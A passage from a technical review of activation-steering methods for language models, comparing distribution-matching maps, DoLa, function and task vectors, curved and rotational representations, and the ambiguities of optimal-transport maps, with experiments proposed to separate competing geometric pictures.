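Dalili and colleagues compared their method with MiMiC and Linear-AcT on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the helpfulness test, their method had the highest win rate against the unsteered model on all four. It gained 2.8 points on Falcon-7B, 7.1 on Mistral-7B, 9.7 on Llama3.1-8B and 1.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. MiMiC and Linear-AcT therefore gained at most 1.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B, too little to make it noticeably more helpful.

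Some comparisons reuse published figures instead of running a method again. Nguyen and colleagues probably copied their toxicity figures for MiMiC on GPT-2 large from Singh and colleagues, because the two sets match. An online scorer can change between two studies, so copied figures are less reliable than new ones.

Where a method edits the model can also affect its score. *Steering by Influence* describes AcT as editing the normalisation layers in Gemma and the feed-forward projections in Llama. On Llama3-8B, however, AcT did far better when it edited attention outputs, so a researcher who followed this description would underestimate it.

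### Steering off Course

The broadest evidence on whether steering works across models comes from Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, who tested three methods other than distribution reshaping. Researchers had originally tried these methods on only a handful of models.

DoLa changes the output probabilities without changing the activations. It uses the unembedding matrix to turn an earlier layer's activation into token probabilities, then favours tokens whose probability rises between that layer and the last, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers. With the settings that gave each model its highest MC1 score on TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the score for two of ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, left it the same for five and lowered it for three. Inside the models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers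 gave little information about which answer was true.

They also found that the original DoLa evaluation had wrongly treated raw scores as log probabilities, which can favour answers because of their length. With proper probabilities, Llama-7B's MC2 score under DoLa fell from 0.64 to 0.52. The score without DoLa was 0.41, so DoLa still improved it, but by only about half as much as first reported.

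Function vectors and task vectors are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. To build a function vector, the researcher averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with ten examples of a task, then sums these averages. The researcher then adds the vector to the activation for a prompt without examples. A task vector is an activation taken from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation for a prompt without them. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tested these techniques on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to about 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

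The table shows how often the steered model exceeded a given fraction of its own accuracy with five examples in the prompt:

| | Half | Three quarters | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy of prompting with examples in only about half of the cases, even with the best layer, strength and number of attention heads for each model and task. The best layer varied widely. On Mistral-7B, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, although the method assumes that a handful are enough. No clear pattern linked the results to the models' size, architecture or training.

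None of these techniques fits a map from one activation distribution to another, so the results don't show that MiMiC, AcT or LinEAS fails on the same models. DoLa's results have almost no bearing on those three methods. Function vectors are the most similar to them, because they add a constant vector, but that vector is a sum of averages and not a difference between source and target. Task vectors send every activation to a single point, which distribution matching is meant to avoid. The results still give reason for caution with all three methods, because good results on two or three models are weak evidence about the next one, and a layer or strength that works on one model may not work on another.

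### The models tested so far

The evidence for fitted maps comes from a narrow range of language models. The main tests of MiMiC, AcT and LinEAS used models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues tested RADIANT on models with up to 13 billion, and the FlowSteer experiments used a model with 32 billion. Outsiders can't test these maps on the strongest commercial models because the companies don't give access to the activations. But larger open models are available, and Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues showed that academic researchers can run steering experiments on models with 70 billion parameters.

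The maps' performance at that size is hard to predict. Llama models with 70 billion parameters have 8,192 coordinates per activation, so a full matrix for one layer has 67 million entries. A few hundred texts would also leave an even larger share of the directions with no measured variance. But task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models in *Steering off Course* with 13 billion parameters or more. Better steering would also help people with bad intentions, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to turn truthful answers into false ones.

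## What the maps reveal about geometry

A map's success is evidence about the geometry of activations only if the map would have failed with other arrangements of them. If adding one vector makes a model polite, that alone doesn't show that the model represents politeness as a direction, because the same edit could work with several quite different arrangements.

### Four pictures of a concept

In the simplest picture, a concept is one direction, so the activation of a polite text equals that of its rude counterpart plus a vector that is the same for every text. In the second, the concept also changes how activations vary within some subspace, so polite text has its own covariance there. In the third, the concept consists of several clusters, such as threats and insults within toxic text. In the fourth, the concept has many possible values, such as the days of the week, and their activations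 lie on a curved surface.

| Picture | Simplest map that should work | What a constant shift gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | Constant shift | Nothing |
| Subspace with its own covariance | Affine map | The cloud's width and slant |
| Several clusters | One map per cluster | The direction for some of the texts |
| Curved surface | A map that follows the curve | Other parts of the curve and intermediate strengths |

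These pictures overlap. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, use a definition that covers most of them. They write an activation as a sum over the features present in the text:

$$h=\sum_f \rho_f\,v_f(z_f).$$

Here $\rho_f$ measures how strongly feature $f$ is present, $z_f$ is its value (such as a particular year), and $v_f(z_f)$ is a unit vector in the feature's own subspace. If $v_f$ is the same for every value, the feature is a single direction. A feature with a few separate values gives a few points, and one with continuous values gives a curve or a surface.

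### Curves for years and colours

Modell and colleagues assume that nearby values of a feature have nearby vectors and that no two values share a vector. The vectors must then have the same topology as the values, so the vectors for the years of a century form an open curve and those for the dates of a year form a loop.

A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of directions, isolated the part that represents years in GPT2-small's layer 7 activations for 1900 to 1999. The resulting activations lie along a curve, and their order along it almost matches the order of the years, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Vectors for colours formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but they came from an OpenAI model that turns a whole text into a single vector, not from the layers of a language model.

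The curves also bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. In Mistral 7B, months and weekdays look like circles in two dimensions, but a third dimension shows them weaving up and down. Modell and colleagues suggest that this bending lets later layers compute more with linear operations. For example, a linear function can't be largest in the middle of a straight line, so a layer could use one to pick out the 1950s if the years lay along a curve, but not if they lay along a straight line.

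A further assumption connects distance in activation space with distance between values. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose that for nearby values it depends only on the distance $d$ between them, as $g(d^2)$. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert v-v'\rVert^2=2-2\,g(d^2)\approx -2g'(0)\,d^2 .$$

The distance between neighbouring points is therefore proportional to $d$. Adding up many short steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to the distance between values. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points is not proportional to the distance between their values, because the line cuts across the bend.

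### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such curves affect what a model writes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations for questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same with the square roots of the model's output probabilities, because the ordinary distance between these square roots is a standard distance between probability distributions.

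The table shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve.

| | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The high values in the first column are partly due to the order and spacing of the letters. If two curves pass through the letters in alphabetical order with roughly even spacing, the length along each curve grows with the number of letters passed, whatever its shape.

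In the more informative steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with each of 50 points along a path from one answer's average activation to another's, and recorded the output. When the path followed the curve, the probability moved through the answers in order. When it was a straight line, the probability jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more probable than any single answer.

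If the activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. An activation there isn't close to any particular day.

Both paths end at the same point, though, so we can learn little from the experiment about maps applied at full strength. The curve also passes through or near the averages for the days in between, where we would expect the model to name those days. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the output follow its natural curve. The activations they found traced the curvature of the activation curve, even though the search had not imposed it. This is good evidence for curved representations of weekdays and ages. Toxicity and truthfulness may be different, since it isn't clear that they have ordered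 values for a curve to pass through.

The bent paths that Jin and colleagues found in FLAS, their learned flow, are weaker evidence about geometry. With ten steps, the early steps had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with the late ones, while the late steps all pointed in similar directions. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires curved paths. But the later layers receive only the end point of the flow, and a network could take a bent path between two points even in a flat space. The training loss depends on the resulting text, plus a small penalty when the last steps for different concepts point the same way, which could itself encourage a bend. The total displacement is more relevant because it does reach the model. It differed between tokens, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, whereas a steering vector would give 1.

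### What the fitted maps allow us to infer

In Singh and colleagues' experiment on biographies, matching the covariance reduced the gender gap more than matching the mean did for all three models. In their dialect experiment, it had no consistent advantage. Rodríguez and colleagues' Linear-AcT, which rescales each neuron, did no better than a mean shift on toxicity. When adding a concept, Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, and the mean shift at about 2.5.

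The gender result shows that the difference in covariance left after equalizing the means still affected a classifier of professions. It doesn't show that the model represents gender through a covariance, because the mix of texts can also make covariances differ. Suppose gender is a constant shift along one axis, and professions form two groups at −2 and +2 on another axis. If men are evenly split between the groups, their variance along the profession axis is 4. If 90% of women are in the group at +2, their variance is 1.44, so the covariances differ even though gender is a single direction.

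The toxicity test could also easily have missed a moderate benefit from rescaling. Both maps left about 0.55% of Gemma2-2B's continuations toxic, or five or six out of 1,000, and the rate varied between runs by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

Adding a concept is a better test because there was more room for improvement. If the source and target had the same spread, Linear-AcT and the mean shift would be nearly the same map and would peak at the same strength. They peaked at different strengths, so the difference in spread affected the output. But the target sentences were all about one topic, while the source sentences were about many. Sentences about football, for example, probably vary less than a mixture of other sentences, regardless of how the model represents football.

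These results are evidence against the idea that the activations for two sets of texts differ only by a constant shift. They don't establish that a concept itself has more structure than a single direction. The cluster and flow experiments don't settle this either, because their edits also differed in strength or in other parts of the method.

The direction that best detects a concept also differs from the one that best steers it. Sadeghi and Becker found this when they added vectors and when they rotated activations, in the cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare. This is consistent with the one-direction picture. Suppose a concept shifts every activation by $(1,0)$, and the two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class. The best linear probe then points along $(1,-0.9)$, 42 degrees away from the shift, because subtracting the second coordinate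 cancels much of the noise in the first.

### The shapes of activation distributions

Measuring activations directly avoids some of these problems because the measurements don't depend on what the model writes. Rodríguez and colleagues report that the standard deviations of neuron activations in Gemma2-2B differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences, and that for most neurons the distribution of activations has a single peak.

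Activations can form clusters even when each neuron's distribution has a single peak. Two equally large bell curves of the same width merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If two clusters are 0.2 standard deviations apart in each of 2,304 neurons, every neuron has a single peak, but the cluster centres are 9.6 standard deviations apart in the full space. Averaging over tokens, as AcT does, also smooths out peaks that might appear in the activations for single tokens.

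A Gaussian curve only roughly describes the activations in a layer. In informal measurements on GPT-2 and Pythia models, the values had heavier tails than a Gaussian, with small extra peaks on both sides of the main one. These measurements pooled all the coordinates of a layer, which can produce both features even if each coordinate is exactly Gaussian. For example, if half the coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 3, about 1.3% of the pooled values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian. A few coordinates with unusual averages would add the small peaks. The outlier coordinates that disrupted FlowSteer's training could have this effect.

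Heavy tails also make covariance maps harder to fit, because a few extreme activations can strongly affect the estimated covariance.

### Direction against length

Several recent methods rotate activations instead of adding a vector, on the theory that a model represents concepts by an activation's direction, not its length. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) reflects undesirable activations across a boundary between the two classes and then adjusts their angle. A reflection preserves length and takes less memory than storing a full rotation matrix for each activation. *Angular Steering*, by Hieu Vu and Tan Nguyen (2025), rotates activations within a fixed two-dimensional plane.

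You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate towards the normalised difference of means, $\mu$. If $\hat h$ is the activation scaled to length 1 and $\theta$ is its angle to $\mu$, the new direction is

$$\hat h'=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat h+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\mu ,$$

and the method then restores the original length. The strength $t$ is the fraction of the angle covered. At $t=1$ every edited activation points along $\mu$, so only its length still depends on the text.

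| | Llama-3.1-8B MC1 | Llama-3.1-8B True\*Info | Qwen2.5-7B MC1 | Qwen2.5-7B True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.2% | 48.2% | 35.9% | 74.4% |
| ITI | 37.7% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 67.8% |
| CAA | 36.0% | 49.7% | 40.2% | 68.0% |
| Spherical Steering | 50.0% | 54.6% | 48.7% | 77.8% |

You et al. attribute these gains on TruthfulQA to preserving length. But their method also sets a separate strength for each token and leaves an activation alone if it already points far enough towards the truthful side, whereas ITI and CAA edit activations regardless of where they point. The table therefore doesn't separate the effect of preserving length from the effect of choosing which activations to edit and how strongly.

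*GGSS* (2026) compares rotation and addition, using the same rule for when to edit, in a study of social bias in four vision-language models. In the models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, the two methods differed by no more than chance. In Pixtral-12B, rotation reduced bias significantly more, and it preserved the score on a general test, which addition lowered by 6.3 percentage points. *GGSS* concludes that geometry becomes decisive with scale, but only one model of that size supports this, and it may differ from the others in more than size.

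In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the underlying theory directly. They trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some probes used whole activations, some used activations scaled to length 1, and some used only length. Scaling to length 1 hardly affected accuracy, and the probes that used only length did little better than chance. So a linear probe can detect these concepts from direction alone.

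Length still affected the quality of the text. If $s$ is the steering direction, we can write an activation of length $r$ as

$$h=r\big(c\,s+\sqrt{1-c^2}\;v\big),$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity between $h$ and $s$, and $v$ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to $s$. Rotation replaces $c$ with a target value $\gamma$ and keeps $r$. Adding enough of $s$ reaches the same $\gamma$ but makes the activation longer. For an activation of length 10 with $c=0$, a target of 0.7 gives:

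| Edit | Part along $s$ | Remaining part | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rotation | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotation, then scaling by 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Addition | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |

The three edited activations point in the same direction. At this target, Aparin and Gaintseva found that scaling by 1.2 after the rotation reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 while changing scores for the intended behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Addition also did less damage than plain rotation at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strong rotation leaves too little room in the activation for other information about the text.

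A transformer's structure suggests how this could work. The next block normalises its input, so it computes nearly the same contribution after all three edits, but the model adds that contribution to activations of different lengths. A contribution of length 2 at right angles to the activation turns the rotated activation by 11 degrees, but turns the longer one produced by addition by only 8. Later layers therefore have more influence over the final direction when the activation is shorter.

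Preserving an activation's length isn't enough to prevent damage. In Aparin and Gaintseva's tests, restoring the original length after adding a fixed vector made little difference. Rotating every activation by the same angle also preserves length, but it caused much higher perplexity at high strengths. They edited only one layer per model and always used a difference-of-means direction, so the best combination of angle and length may differ in other setups.

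### Many maps fit the same two clouds

Even a map that matches the mean and covariance perfectly doesn't determine which source activation belongs with which target activation. Every map of the form

$$T(h)=\mu_Q+\Sigma_Q^{1/2}\,R\,\Sigma_P^{-1/2}(h-\mu_P),$$

where $R$ is a rotation or reflection, gives the moved cloud the target's mean and covariance. The factor $\Sigma_P^{-1/2}$ whitens the source, $R$ turns the resulting round cloud about its centre, and $\Sigma_Q^{1/2}$ gives it the target's shape. In 2,304 dimensions, choosing $R$ means choosing about 2.65 million numbers that the two covariances leave open.

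If the source and target are both standard Gaussians, the map $T(h)=-h$ matches the whole distribution, not just these two statistics. But it sends every activation to the opposite side of the distribution, so an activation from a text about nurses might end up where the model normally represents something unrelated. The identity map matches the distributions equally well, and the minimal-change rule selects it because the average squared distance moved is 0, compared with 9,216 for the sign flip.

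We can't tell these two maps apart by comparing the edited and target clouds, however many activations we use. The pairing of individual activations comes entirely from the rule that the map should move them as little as possible. If an optimal transport map preserves the meaning of each text, this is evidence that small movements tend to preserve meaning, not that the two clouds contained the correct pairing.

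### What counts as a small change

The rule also depends on how we measure movement. Singh and colleagues note in passing that optimal transport can use a non-Euclidean distance. We could replace the squared distance $\lVert D\rVert^2$ with $D^\top G D$, where $D$ is the displacement and $G$ is a positive matrix that gives more weight to movement in some directions.

The earlier argument for the constant shift holds for every $G$, so it is still the best map for matching the means. The map that matches the covariance does change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with an upright source ellipse and a slanted target, suppose squared movement along the first coordinate costs ten times as much as along the second. The best matrix is then

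$$A_G=\begin{pmatrix}2.8&0.2\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{instead of}\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Source activation | Equal costs | First coordinate ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (7, 4) | (6.2, 4) |
| (1, −2) | (3, 0) | (5.4, 2) |

Both maps match the target's mean and covariance exactly, but they send $(1,-2)$ to different points. Neither map describes the data more accurately.

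We could choose $G$ according to how strongly the output responds to movement in each direction, much as Entesari and colleagues do in their penalty on steering vectors. Wurgaft and colleagues let the measure of distance vary across activation space. In their account, assuming that the space is flat gives linear steering, and measuring distance along the model's natural activations gives steering along a curve.

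### Effects by an unusual route

An edit can also work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, affect the logit of an insult, which is

$$-x-3\max(0,\,y-2).$$

In ordinary text, $y$ stays below 2, so the model avoids insults only through $x$. Raising $y$ from 0 to 4 lowers the logit by 6. The edit works well, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model represents toxicity in $y$.

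Matching the whole target distribution would prevent this mistake, because $y$ stays below 2 in the target texts too. Methods that push activations beyond the target are more likely to make it. The mean shift added concepts best at 2.5 times the distance to the target mean, and RADIANT produced the most truthful answers with a safety margin far larger than its probes required. Such edits may move activations into regions that ordinary text rarely reaches, where a successful edit is weak evidence about how the model normally processes text.

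### Experiments that could separate the pictures

Paired texts would show how individual activations move, which two separate clouds cannot. A researcher could rewrite each toxic comment as a harmless one with the same meaning and similar wording, then record how far and in which direction its activation moves. In the one-direction picture, every pair has nearly the same displacement. In the covariance picture, the displacement is an affine function of the starting activation. Clusters would give a few distinct groups of displacements, and a curved surface would make the displacement change smoothly but nonlinearly. The researcher could fit all four models on half of the pairs and compare their predictions on the other half. The rewrites would need to keep length and vocabulary similar, because changes in either would also move the activations.

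For biographies, an easier first step would be to give the male and female samples the same mix of professions. If most of the difference in covariance then disappeared, it would have come from the choice of texts. If the difference remained and matching the covariances still reduced the gender gap, the case for a covariance specific to gender would be stronger.

Because $R$ can be chosen freely, a researcher could run another test by starting from the optimal transport map and adding a rotation within a few directions before giving the cloud its target shape. The mean and covariance would stay the same, so any change in the text would have to come from the pairing of activations or from finer features of the distribution. Rotating different groups of directions by the same angle would show where the pairing matters. Comparing several choices of $G$ in a similar way could show which measure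 of movement best preserves a text's meaning.

Researchers could look for curves in concepts such as politeness or toxicity by using texts that people have rated on a scale. They would fit a map from activations at one end of the scale to those at the other, apply it at half strength, and compare the result with activations from texts rated in the middle. The edited activations should lie among the natural ones if the concept follows a straight line. If it follows a curve, they should miss the natural ones in a consistent direction, as the straight line between Monday and Thursday misses Tuesday and Wednesday.

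To test whether an edit uses the model's normal route, a researcher would first look in later layers for the attention heads and feed-forward units whose activity changes when the text itself becomes harmless. They would then apply the edit to toxic text while holding those components at their unedited values. If the reduction in toxicity disappears, the edit depends on components that the model also uses for naturally harmless text. If the reduction remains, the edit is probably working by another route.
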